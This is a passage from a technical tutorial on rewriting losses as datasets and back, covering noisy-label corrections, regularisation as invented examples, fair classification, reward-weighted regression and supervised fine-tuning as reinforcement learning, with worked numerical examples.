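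A case with four positive points shows how. One point is at (100, 0), one at (1, 5) and two at (1, −1). The model's score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a positive score means a positive prediction. With clean labels, any positive $w_1$ with $w_2 = 0$ classifies all four correctly. If 10% of the labels at each point are negative instead, a flexible model would predict 0.9 everywhere and still classify every point correctly. The linear model can't predict 0.9 everywhere, because a $w_1$ large enough for the near points would make it far too confident at (100, 0). Log loss is lowest near $w_1 = 0.023$ and $w_2 = 0.188$, where the predictions are 0.91 at (100, 0), 0.72 at (1, 5) and 0.46 at (1, −1), so the model misclassifies the two points at (1, −1).

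Changing either the loss or the model can fix this. Van Rooyen and colleagues propose the "unhinged" loss, which is 1 minus the score for a positive label and 1 plus the score for a negative one. The two values add up to 2, so uniform noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant. With a cap on the size of the weights, the best weight vector for this example points in the direction of the sum of the four points, (103, 3), and classifies all of them correctly with or without the noise. *What killed the Convex Booster ?* (2022) keeps the loss but replaces the linear model, and finds that richer models learn the optimal predictor from Long and Servedio's data at any noise level. Before relying on an equivalence that holds at the optimum, one therefore has to check that the model can reach that optimum.

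### Penalties written as examples

Some changes to the loss never mention the labels. A ridge penalty adds $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$ to the squared error of a linear regression, to keep the weights small. For each weight $w_j$, add one invented example whose input is $\sqrt{\lambda}$ in position $j$ and zero elsewhere, and whose target is 0. The model's prediction for it is $\sqrt{\lambda}\,w_j$, so its squared error is

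$$(0 - \sqrt{\lambda}\,w_j)^2 = \lambda w_j^2.$$

Summed over $j$, the squared errors on the invented examples equal the ridge penalty at every setting of the weights. For example, with one weight and two data points, $x = 1, y = 2$ and $x = 2, y = 4$, the best weight is 2. Adding the example $x = \sqrt{5}, y = 0$ lowers it to $10/(5+5) = 1$, which is also the best weight for the original two points under a ridge penalty with $\lambda = 5$.

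The trick depends on an input that isolates a single weight. It still works approximately in two-class logistic regression, because an invented example labelled half positive and half negative has a log loss of about $\log 2 + z^2/8$ when the score $z$ is small. In a deep network, generally no input isolates one weight because the output depends on many of them together, but a designer can still search for data that move the weights in a chosen way.

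Random noise on the inputs also acts as a penalty. For a linear model the calculation is exact. If the noise $\xi$ has mean zero and variance $\eta^2$, the average of $(w(x+\xi) - t)^2$ is $(wx - t)^2 + \eta^2 w^2$, which is a ridge penalty again. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extends this to networks with small noise. For a network with one input and one output $y(x)$, expanding the squared error to second order in the noise adds

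$$\eta^2\left[\left(\frac{dy}{dx}\right)^2 + (y - t)\frac{d^2y}{dx^2}\right].$$

The first term penalises outputs that change steeply with the input. The second can be negative, but at the optimum it averages to zero to order $\eta^2$, because the output is close to the average target for each input. Keeping only the first term therefore leaves the optimum unchanged to the same order, though the two training objectives differ elsewhere. Bishop's argument assumes plenty of data and a flexible network, and the program must draw new noise each time it shows the network an example.

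For log loss, Bishop finds that the slope penalty gains a factor of $1/(y(1-y))$. The penalty for a given slope in the predicted probability is therefore about 25 times as large at 0.99 as at 0.5.

### Changing the loss to undo bad labels

The conversion also runs the other way, from bad data to a loss that compensates for them. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, consider two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, where a known share $\rho_{+}$ of positives carries a negative label and a share $\rho_{-}$ of negatives carries a positive one. Their corrected loss for a recorded label $y$ is

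$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(-y)}{1-\rho_{+}-\rho_{-}}.$$

Averaged over the flips, it equals the original loss on the true label. To check a case, let a clinic record 20% of sick patients as healthy and 10% of healthy patients as sick. The corrected losses are

- recorded sick: $\big(0.9\,\ell(\text{sick}) - 0.2\,\ell(\text{healthy})\big)/0.7$
- recorded healthy: $\big(0.8\,\ell(\text{healthy}) - 0.1\,\ell(\text{sick})\big)/0.7$

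A truly sick patient gets the first loss 80% of the time and the second 20%. On average, the healthy terms cancel and the sick terms add up to $(0.72 - 0.02)\,\ell(\text{sick})/0.7 = \ell(\text{sick})$.

Under log loss, a record of "sick" now acts like a soft label of 1.29 sick and −0.29 healthy, which no dataset can contain. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) shows that when the noise is uniform over the classes, the correction is label smoothing with a negative smoothing rate. The negative coefficient is also a hazard in training, because the corrected loss on a record of "sick" falls without limit as the model becomes certain that the patient is sick. A network that memorises its data can therefore keep lowering the loss forever.

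A designer who needs only the decisions can avoid negative numbers. Natarajan and colleagues prove that, with suitable class weights, every classifier's weighted error rate on the noisy labels is a constant multiple of its clean error rate plus another constant. In the clinic, mistakes get a weight of 0.55 for patients recorded as sick and 0.45 for the rest. The predicted probabilities are still distorted. An ideal model trained with log loss and these weights would give a patient who is certainly sick a 0.83 probability of being sick.

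Patrini and colleagues extend the correction to many classes and compare it with forward correction, which passes the model's predictions through the noise before scoring them. If the model gives a patient probability $p$ of being sick, the program computes the chance of a "sick" record, $0.8p + 0.1(1-p)$, and applies ordinary log loss to that. This has the right optimum, but not the right expected loss elsewhere. In one test, they mislabelled 60% of the images in five of ten classes, for example by labelling trucks as cars. With the flip rates known, a 32-layer network reached 53.6% accuracy without correction, 74.3% with the correction that preserves the expected loss, and 87.6% with forward correction. Clean labels gave 90.1%. These are single runs, but forward correction was also clearly better on a harder set of 100 classes. Patrini and colleagues suspect that numerical trouble or changed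 curvature explains the gap, since the theory favours neither method in the limit of unlimited data.

Negative coefficients can even make it possible to train a classifier without labelled items. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) uses two unlabelled collections with different known shares of positives. Suppose these shares are 90% and 40%, and 30% of the cases the classifier will face are positive. Each item in the first collection then contributes 0.36 times its loss as a positive minus 0.56 times its loss as a negative. Each item in the second contributes 1.26 times its loss as a negative minus 0.06 times its loss as a positive. The average contributions from the two collections add up, in expectation, to the ordinary expected loss. Lu and colleagues prove that no such rewriting exists, in general, for a single collection.

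### A constraint as a sequence of datasets

A designer may also want to impose a condition on the classifier as a whole, such as approving loans at the same rate in two groups. No single applicant's label expresses this. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn it into a series of ordinary weighted problems. Their method puts a price on the gap between the groups. With two groups of equal size, and group 1 approved too often, it adds an amount $\delta$ to the cost of approving anyone in group 1 and subtracts $\delta$ in group 2. Whichever decision is then cheaper becomes the applicant's new label, and the difference in cost becomes the weight:

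| Applicant | New label and weight, $\delta = 0.3$ | New label and weight, $\delta = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | approve, 0.7 | refuse, 0.2 |
| Group 1, defaulted | refuse, 1.3 | refuse, 2.2 |
| Group 2, repaid | approve, 1.3 | approve, 2.2 |
| Group 2, defaulted | refuse, 0.7 | approve, 0.2 |

A small penalty on the gap only reweights the records, while a penalty above 1 reverses some labels. The program trains a classifier on the new data, measures the remaining gap, adjusts the penalty and trains again. The resulting system picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this mixture comes close to the lowest error any mixture can achieve under the constraint.

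The right penalty for violating the constraint depends on how the classifiers respond to it, so nobody can write down the final dataset in advance. Even with the right penalty, one dataset is not enough, because every classifier in the best mixture is an equally good solution to the weighted problem. Training returns only one of them, which may violate the constraint on its own. On four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, the method generally matched or beat earlier methods that transform the data once. One-off reweighting often left a substantial gap between the groups, and one-off relabelling often had a higher error than necessary for the gap it achieved.

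## Can reinforcement learning be written as weighted supervised learning?

Weighted supervised learning can exactly reproduce a single step of reinforcement learning. Over many steps, how closely the two match depends on how often the program draws new answers from the model, because reinforcement learning, like Agarwal and colleagues' fairness method, needs new data as the model changes.

### One step on sampled answers

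The policy gradient is the average of $r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$ over the model's own answers. A program estimates it by sampling $N$ answers, grading them and computing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i).$$

This estimate is called REINFORCE, after an algorithm that Williams published in 1992. It is identical to the step that ordinary log-loss training would take on a dataset of those $N$ answers, with each answer weighted by its reward.

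In the running example, the model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose ten samples happen to contain six As, three Bs and one C. The As get weight 0 and drop out, each B counts once, and the C counts twice. The average push on the three scores is

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\big[3\,(-0.6,\,0.7,\,-0.1) + 2\,(-0.6,\,-0.3,\,0.9)\big],$$

which comes to (−0.30, 0.15, 0.15), the policy gradient.

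An ordinary fine-tuning program can take a policy-gradient step without changing its loss, if the answers are sampled and graded separately beforehand. The reward is used only as a weight, so it doesn't have to be differentiable and can come from a unit test or a human grader. If the rewards are non-negative whole numbers, the program doesn't need weights, because the dataset can include each answer as many times as its reward.

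The identity holds for only one step. If the program keeps training on the same ten answers after that, it no longer follows the policy gradient, and we need another argument for why the expected reward should rise.

### Reward-weighted regression

Dayan and Hinton supplied such an argument in 1997. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that produced the samples. The expected reward of any other policy $\pi$ is an average over the old policy's answers, with a correction for the change in probabilities:

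$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, r(y)\, \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

This rewriting, called importance sampling, requires the old policy to give some probability to every answer that the new one can give. For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. If no reward is negative, we can apply this to the ratio of probabilities:

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, r(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

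Only $\log \pi(y)$ on the right side depends on the new policy, so maximizing that side is the same as minimizing log loss on the old answers, weighted by reward. The two sides are equal at $\pi = \pi_{\text{old}}$ and have the same gradient there, which recovers the one-step result. Away from that point, the right side is at most the expected reward, so any policy that raises the right side above its starting value also raises the expected reward.

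The bound assumes non-negative weights and an average over all of the old policy's answers. Practical policy-gradient programs usually have some negative weights and only a small batch, so the bound doesn't contradict OpenAI's warning that repeatedly lowering a policy-gradient loss on one batch can ruin the policy.

A flexible model maximizes the right side by matching the reward-weighted frequencies:

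$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, r(y)}{J(\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

Reward-weighted regression (RWR), which Peters and Schaal introduced for robot control in 2007, repeats this fit, sampling new answers from the new policy each time. Two rounds on the running example give:

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
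| After round 2 | 0 | 3/7 | 4/7 | 1.57 |

(A softmax policy can approach a probability of zero but never reach it, so these are the limits of each fit.) Substituting the update into the expected reward shows that each round raises it by exactly the variance of the rewards divided by their mean. In the first round this is $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$. The expected reward stops rising only when every answer the policy still gives has the same reward.

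Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, present the same algorithm as a search over two things at once, the policy $\pi$ and a data distribution $q$. They start from the logarithm of the expected reward and apply Jensen's inequality, by which the log of an average is at least the average of the logs:

$$\log J(\pi) \ge \sum_y q(y) \log r(y) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

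RWR alternates between two steps. The first holds the data distribution $q$ fixed and finds the policy that minimizes log loss on data from $q$. The second holds the policy fixed and finds the $q$ that best balances high reward against staying close to what the policy already produces. The exact solution to the second step is $q(y) \propto \pi(y)\,r(y)$. The reward therefore affects only the choice of data, and the policy's loss is always log loss.

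The bound from Jensen's inequality is also tighter. In the first round of the example, the mean reward is 1.4. The earlier inequality gives a lower bound of 0.99, and this one gives 1.32. The same policy maximizes both bounds for a given batch of samples, so the choice between them doesn't affect training.

Adding 1 to every reward leaves the expected on-policy policy gradient unchanged, by the score identity, but it changes the result of RWR. The first round now gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with a mean reward of only 0.8 on the original scale. The two runs start in the same direction, but with the shifted weights, answer A keeps much of its probability. Later rounds are slower too, since each one multiplies the ratio of C to B by 3/2 instead of 2.

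### When does repeated fitting reach the best policy?

The bound proves that each round does not lower the expected reward, but training could still stall at a mediocre policy. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove that it doesn't, under stated conditions. Their theorem covers tasks with many steps, where the weight on an action is its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. If $Q(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the policy's average return there, the update is

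$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s).$$

The proof requires strictly positive rewards and a starting policy that gives every action nonzero probability. It also requires an exact fit at every round, with true average returns and no restriction on what the policy can represent. Neural networks trained on samples do not meet this requirement.

With finitely many situations and actions, the shortfall from the best policy after $n$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $\alpha^n$, for some $\alpha$ below 1. In the running example, the shortfall is 0.6 after one round, then 0.43, 0.27 and 0.16, with each round coming closer to halving it. With continuous actions, convergence can be slower than any such rate.

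This theorem doesn't cover the running example either, because answer A has a reward of zero. That is harmless here because A is the worst answer and loses its probability in the first round. In general, though, zero rewards let the policy's support shrink during training, and Štrupl and colleagues only discuss how the proof would have to change. Adding a small constant to the rewards restores the condition but slows convergence, as with the shift above. In a small maze test, they gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.001 for every other move. The return, averaged over 100 random starting policies, converged smoothly to the optimum.

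A batch of sampled answers can miss an answer that an exact average would include. Ten answers from the starting policy contain no C about 35% of the time. A program that fits such a batch exactly removes C permanently, and the policy ends up answering B. Real programs usually stop well short of an exact fit, so C keeps some probability.

### Exponential weights

Peng and colleagues (2019) proposed a variant, advantage-weighted regression, with weights that are positive whatever the sign of the rewards. The weight on an action is $e^{A/\beta}$, where the advantage $A$ is the action's return minus the average return in that situation, and $\beta$ is a temperature set by the designer. For a single prompt, subtracting the average multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it cancels when we rescale:

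$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k \pi_{\text{old}}(k)\, e^{r(k)/\beta}.$$

This policy maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. To see why, substitute the definition of $\pi_{\text{new}}$ into the penalized objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}).$$

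The first term on the right is a constant, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi_{\text{new}}$.

With $\beta = 1$, one round takes the running example to (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) and a mean reward of 1.06. With $\beta = 0.25$, it gives (0.002, 0.05, 0.95) and a mean reward of 1.94. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The 1 contributes nothing on average for on-policy answers, by the score identity, so the first step is nearly the policy gradient divided by $\beta$.

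Exponential weights can favor a worse action when the reward is noisy. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample to Peters and Schaal's earlier claim that transforming rewards this way leaves the best policy unchanged. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2/3. If each sampled reward $r$ becomes a weight of $3^r$, the first action's weight is always 3, while the second's averages $\tfrac13 \times 9 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = 11/3$. Repeated fitting therefore converges to the second action, which is worse. Exponentiating the average rewards would keep the right order, but a program that weights individual samples doesn't have access to the averages. For this reason, Štrupl and colleagues' convergence theorem allows only linear changes to the reward.

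### Keeping only the correct answers

The most common version in language-model training is RWR with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program samples several answers to each problem, discards the wrong ones, fine-tunes on the rest and repeats. Wang and colleagues list several systems that have used this method or a close variant, including STaR, RAFT, ReST and the rejection-sampling stage of Llama 2.

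The target of each round is the old policy restricted to its correct answers. A model that fitted this target exactly would answer every problem in the dataset correctly after one round, so the reasons to repeat are imperfect fitting and generalization. A problem the model never solves contributes no data, but training on easier problems may let the model solve it by the next round. Among the problems that do contribute, one with a 90% success rate supplies nine times as many training answers as one with a 10% success rate if the program samples equally often from each.

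When rewards are graded, the designer has to choose a pass mark. In the running example, keeping every answer with a reward of at least 1 gives (0, 0.75, 0.25) and a mean reward of 1.25. Further rounds change nothing, because both remaining answers pass. Keeping only answers with a reward of 2 reaches the optimum in one round but discards nine samples in ten. A high pass mark can also favour actions that score well by luck. With Štrupl and colleagues' two actions, a pass mark of 2 would keep only the gamble. Russo (2026) concludes more generally in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that thresholds can amplify improvement while training the policy towards something other than the true objective.

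For a genuine pass-or-fail objective, Russo proves that exact imitation of successes cannot make the policy worse. Consider a single choice between two actions that the policy picks equally often, one succeeding 80% of the time and the other 40%. Of the successes, two thirds used the first action, so the new policy picks it with probability 2/3, and the success rate rises from 60% to 66.7%. The relative improvement is 1/9. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far the policy has moved, is

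$$\sum_a \frac{(\pi_{\text{new}}(a) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a))^2}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)} = \frac{1/36}{1/2} + \frac{1/36}{1/2} = \frac19.$$

This match holds in general. Russo shows that imitating successes gives the best improvement available within a limit on this divergence, and that the data set the limit. If the two actions had success rates of 51% and 49%, the policy would barely change, so slow progress can be detected by measuring how little the policy changes.

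The guarantee depends on imitating successes at the task the policy was attempting. Some methods also relabel failures as successes at a different task. If a robot told to reach one place ends up at another, its attempt becomes a successful example of reaching the second place (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020). *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) showed that relabelling followed by imitation is not guaranteed to improve the policy.

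Imitating relabelled episodes can even make a policy worse. Consider a robot that receives the commands "left" and "right" equally often and has two actions. Action L ends on the left 60% of the time and on the right otherwise, and action R does the reverse. The robot already follows the best policy, choosing L for "left" and R for "right", and succeeds 60% of the time. Relabelling pools all the episodes that ended on the left as examples for the command "left". Of these, 60% used L and 40% used R, because some came from failed attempts to go right. A policy that imitates the pool chooses L only 60% of the time when told to go left, so its success rate falls to $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$. Without relabelling, the policy would have stayed at 60%, because every successful episode for "left" used L. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues prove that a simple modification of the relabelling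 methods guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

### Curated data as a reinforcement-learning objective

Filtering also suggests a reading of supervised fine-tuning in general. Developers often fine-tune on a set of good answers that someone selected from a larger pool. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, treat the selection as a reward of 1 for the answers that were kept and 0 for the rest. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the policy behind the pool, and $c$ the share of its answers that pass. The earlier inequality then becomes

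$$J(\pi) \ge c\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{kept}}\big[\log \pi(y)\big] + \text{constant},$$

and the right side is minus the SFT loss, up to scale and a constant. SFT on curated data therefore maximizes a lower bound on expected reward.

The bound is useful because its constant terms make it equal to the expected reward when $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result but then drops these terms from the stated bound. For text, the remaining inequality is trivially true of every policy, because log-probabilities are never positive and this reward is never negative.

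The bound loosens as the model moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as Qin and Springenberg acknowledge, and it can become infinitely loose. Suppose B and C both count as correct in the running example, so the curated data contain three Bs for every C. A model that always answers C is always correct, but its log loss on the recorded Bs is infinite. SFT trains the model to reproduce the mix of correct answers in the data, even though any mix of correct answers would earn the same reward.

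Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) adds a correction that multiplies each example's weight by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is a distribution the designer keeps close to the current model. If $q$ equals the current model, recomputed at each step and treated as a constant, the expected gradient is exactly the policy gradient for the pass-or-fail reward.

Suppose the model's probabilities for A, B and C are now 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Plain SFT pulls them towards (0, 0.75, 0.25), which lowers the score of C, a correct answer. The importance weights are $0.2/0.3 = 0.67$ for B and $0.6/0.1 = 6$ for C. They change the ratio of B to C in the data from 3:1 to 1:3, which matches the current model. Training then pulls the probabilities towards (0, 0.25, 0.75), which raises the scores of both correct answers and lowers A's.

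The dataset stays fixed, but its weights now depend on the model and can grow very large. The program keeps them within a range to limit the resulting noise. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which tested the method, gives the original range as 0.2 to 1.8. Capping C's weight at 1.8 in the example would push its score down again, but less strongly than plain SFT. The stable version is therefore a compromise between SFT and the policy gradient.

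Qin and Springenberg compared a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way with s1 and s1.1, two models of the same size that other researchers had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions:

| Test | s1 | s1.1 | iw-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 56.7% | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025, first paper | 26.7% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 93.0% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
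| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.6% | 63.6% | 64.1% |

The most prominent gain, on AIME 2024, is three more problems solved out of 30. The method scores lower than s1.1 on two of the four tests and barely higher on a third, so these results are weak evidence that the tighter bound matters in practice.

The independent test, in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found that iw-SFT improved a model's mathematics but made it much worse at following instructions. Its score rose from 11.3% to 17.6% on AIME 2024 and from 8.8% to 20.3% on AIME 2025, but fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The paper's own method, which limits how far each update can move the policy, scored higher than iw-SFT on both AIME tests and kept the IFEval score at 71.3%. Tightening the bound on the reward for one kind of task doesn't protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

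### Freezing the samples

REINFORCE draws new answers after every step, while RWR fits each batch completely before drawing more. Wang and colleagues study the range between them by drawing new answers every $S$ steps. They work with a bandit, a single prompt with a fixed set of answers, and non-negative average rewards. Their convergence theorems further assume a softmax policy, strictly positive average rewards, a single best answer and exact gradients.

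Let $\pi_b$ be the policy at the start of a stage of $S$ steps, and $\mu(y)$ the average reward of answer $y$. Throughout the stage, the expected update is

$$-J(\pi_b)\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(q_b \,\|\, \pi_\theta), \qquad q_b(y) = \frac{\pi_b(y)\,\mu(y)}{J(\pi_b)}.$$

Each stage is thus ordinary supervised learning with fixed weights and has the same target as a round of RWR. The model affects the weights only between stages.

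For a small enough step size $\eta$ and any fixed $S$, the shortfall from the best possible reward eventually falls in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the total number of gradient steps. Wang and colleagues prove both an upper and a lower bound of this order, so no choice of $S$ gives a better long-run rate. The reason is how much a stage can achieve. If it starts with a shortfall $d$, it reduces it by an amount of order

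$$\min(\eta S d^2,\; d).$$

While the shortfall $d$ is above $1/(\eta S)$, each stage removes a constant fraction of it, as RWR does. Once $d$ falls below $1/(\eta S)$, the policy hardly moves during a stage, so $S$ steps on frozen answers achieve about as much as $S$ on-policy steps. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $S = 100$, this threshold is roughly 0.1, ignoring constants.

Štrupl and colleagues' faster rate doesn't conflict with this, because they count complete fits rather than individual gradient steps. A softmax policy's gradients shrink as it approaches certainty, so each complete fit takes more and more steps.

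A small calculation shows why on-policy training can be so slow when the best answer starts with a very low probability. Take three answers with average rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose the policy gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.69 and 0.30. The expected reward is 0.661. An on-policy step changes each score in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(\mu(y) - J)$, which gives

$$(0.003,\; 0.165,\; -0.168).$$

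The best answer's score rises, but the second-best answer's score rises about fifty times as fast, so the best answer becomes less likely. As it loses probability, its gradient weakens, and training can stay near the second-best answer for a very long time.

If the program freezes the samples and fits them fully, the target gives the best answer a probability of $0.01 \times 1/0.661 = 0.015$, about 50% higher than before. Each further round multiplies the ratio of its probability to the second-best answer's by $1/0.9$, so the best answer becomes the more likely one after about 40 rounds. This helps only if $S$ is large enough for a fairly complete fit, because the first few steps on frozen samples are almost the same as on-policy steps.

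Wang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10 and 100 answers, where the best answer earned 1 and the next best 0.7. On-policy training improved quickly, then stayed for a long time at a shortfall of 0.3, which matches the second-best answer. With $S = 512$, the shortfall kept falling until it was close to zero. In other simulations with 100 answers, the best answer started out as the most likely. When its starting probability was 0.9, the curves for different values of $S$ nearly coincided. When it was 0.7 and the step size was larger, training with a large $S$ fell behind at first and then caught up.

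Exact gradients make the weak start look easier than it is. A program that samples would draw an answer with probability 0.001 about once in a thousand tries, and until it draws that answer, the answer's reward cannot affect the weights. How many samples the method needs and how it behaves when many prompts share one network remain open questions.

A stage cannot take the policy past its target, however long the stage lasts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes this point about training on positive examples alone, which keeps the policy close to the distribution that produced them and so limits progress until the model samples again. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a system that trains agents to operate computers and refreshes its data between rounds. Each round restarts from the same base model to avoid drift and fine-tunes it on all the verified successes collected so far. The target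 is then a mixture of successes from every round, so it changes more slowly than in RWR, where only the latest policy supplies the data. To get past the plateau this training reaches, *CUA-Master* adds a final stage of reinforcement learning in live computer environments.

### Weighted fitting against the policy gradient

Sin, Feng and colleagues (November 2026) directly compared the two kinds of weight in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*. They trained agents to gather enough evidence before answering, for example by lifting cups to find a hidden object. At each point in an episode, the program samples several possible next turns from a frozen copy of the model and scores them. It then takes gradient steps on the weighted log loss until the model's KL divergence from the copy reaches a set value.

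One learner weights each turn by the exponential of its reward divided by a temperature, with the weights rescaled to sum to one. This is a form of advantage-weighted regression. The other learner uses a policy gradient and weights each turn by its reward minus the average reward of the other turns. For three turns with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first learner's weights at a temperature of 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the second's are proportional to 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The first learner still gives the worst turn a small positive weight, while the second pushes that turn's probability down.

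The tests covered three vision-language models, two with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on three benchmarks each. Average accuracy was 25.6% before training, 36.0% with exponential weights and 42.7% with the policy gradient. Part of the difference between the two methods comes from the reward, which also scored the agents' stated beliefs in the exponential version. When both methods used the same reward, the policy gradient averaged 38.5%.

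The remaining gap of 2.5 points is not strong evidence for either learner. The policy gradient did better in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but its 10.8-point lead in one of them accounts for almost half of the total difference. When Sin and colleagues repeated the policy-gradient training of one model with small changes to the settings, accuracy on a benchmark varied by up to 4 points. The accuracy figures also compare learners that used different amounts of computing time, since exponential weights needed only 32% to 44% as much as the policy gradient.

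## Can supervised fine-tuning be written as reinforcement learning?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no rewards, yet one line of algebra turns its gradient into a policy gradient. Let $y^*$ be the recorded answer to a prompt. Then

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^*) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y),$$

because every term except the one for $y^*$ is zero, and in that term the two probabilities cancel. The right side describes a kind of on-policy reinforcement learning. The model samples an answer and gets a reward of 1 for an exact match with the recorded answer and 0 for anything else. The program then multiplies the reward by one over the model's probability of that answer.

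Suppose B is the recorded answer in the running example, where the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model samples B 30% of the time, and each time the weight is $1/0.3 \approx 3.33$. The weight cancels the sampling probability, so the average update to the three scores is (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), which is the SFT step. Without the weight, the average would be (−0.18, 0.21, −0.03), which is the policy gradient for a reward of 1 on B.

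If the data contain several answers to the prompt, with frequencies $q$, the weighted reward of answer $y$ becomes $q(y)/\pi(y)$. When the policy matches the data, every answer has a weighted reward of 1, and the expected gradient is zero by the score identity, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] = 0$.

### Cancelling the weight

Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's tendency to generalize worse than reinforcement learning to the inverse-probability weight. This weight is very large when the model gives the recorded answer a low probability, and they argue that such large weights destabilize training and make the model overfit. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), applies the weighting by the model's current probability $p$ described earlier, which cancels the inverse-probability weight and makes the step $\nabla p$.

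A program that minimized $-p$, with no weights at all, would take exactly the same step on every batch. DFT is therefore log loss on data with model-dependent weights, and it is also a different loss on unweighted data. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, place both losses in one family, $(1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$, which approaches log loss as $\alpha$ goes to zero and equals $1-p$ at $\alpha = 1$. The upward push on the recorded answer's score is $p^\alpha(1-p)$:

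| Probability of the recorded answer | Push from log loss | Push from DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT nearly ignores answers that the model considers very unlikely. If the model initially gives the recorded answer a small probability $p$, log loss takes on the order of $\log(1/p)$ steps to make that answer likely, while DFT takes on the order of $1/p$. For $p = 0.001$, ignoring constants, that is about 7 steps for log loss and 1,000 for DFT.

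The two losses can also have different optima. If 60% of the records say B and 40% say C, log loss is lowest when the policy matches those frequencies. DFT's loss is $-0.6\,\pi(B) - 0.4\,\pi(C)$, which is lowest when the policy always answers B. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for a procedure that repeatedly fits the weighted data exactly and then updates the weights. Each fit multiplies the ratio of B's probability to C's by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, so the most common answer ends up with all the probability. This procedure is reward-weighted regression with each answer's frequency as its reward.

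When every prompt has a single recorded answer, the optima coincide, and the methods differ only in what the model learns first.

### Does the rewriting reveal a flaw?

The identity holds for any dataset, good or bad, and for any model trained with log loss, including image classifiers and language models in pretraining, so it isn't by itself evidence that SFT is flawed. The inverse-probability weight appears only because we chose to average over the model's own answers. In the running example, the same SFT gradient has a constant weight of 3 if we average over answers picked uniformly at random, and a weight of 1 if we average over the recorded data.

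The weight also does not make the gradient explode, although *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. The SFT push on each score lies between −1 and 1 however unlikely the recorded answer is, because the small chance of sampling that answer cancels the large weight. A program that sampled from the model and waited for a match would, with $p = 0.001$, get nothing 999 times in a thousand and then take a step with a weight of 1,000. SFT does not have this unbounded variance, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to it, because it reads the answer from the dataset instead of sampling.

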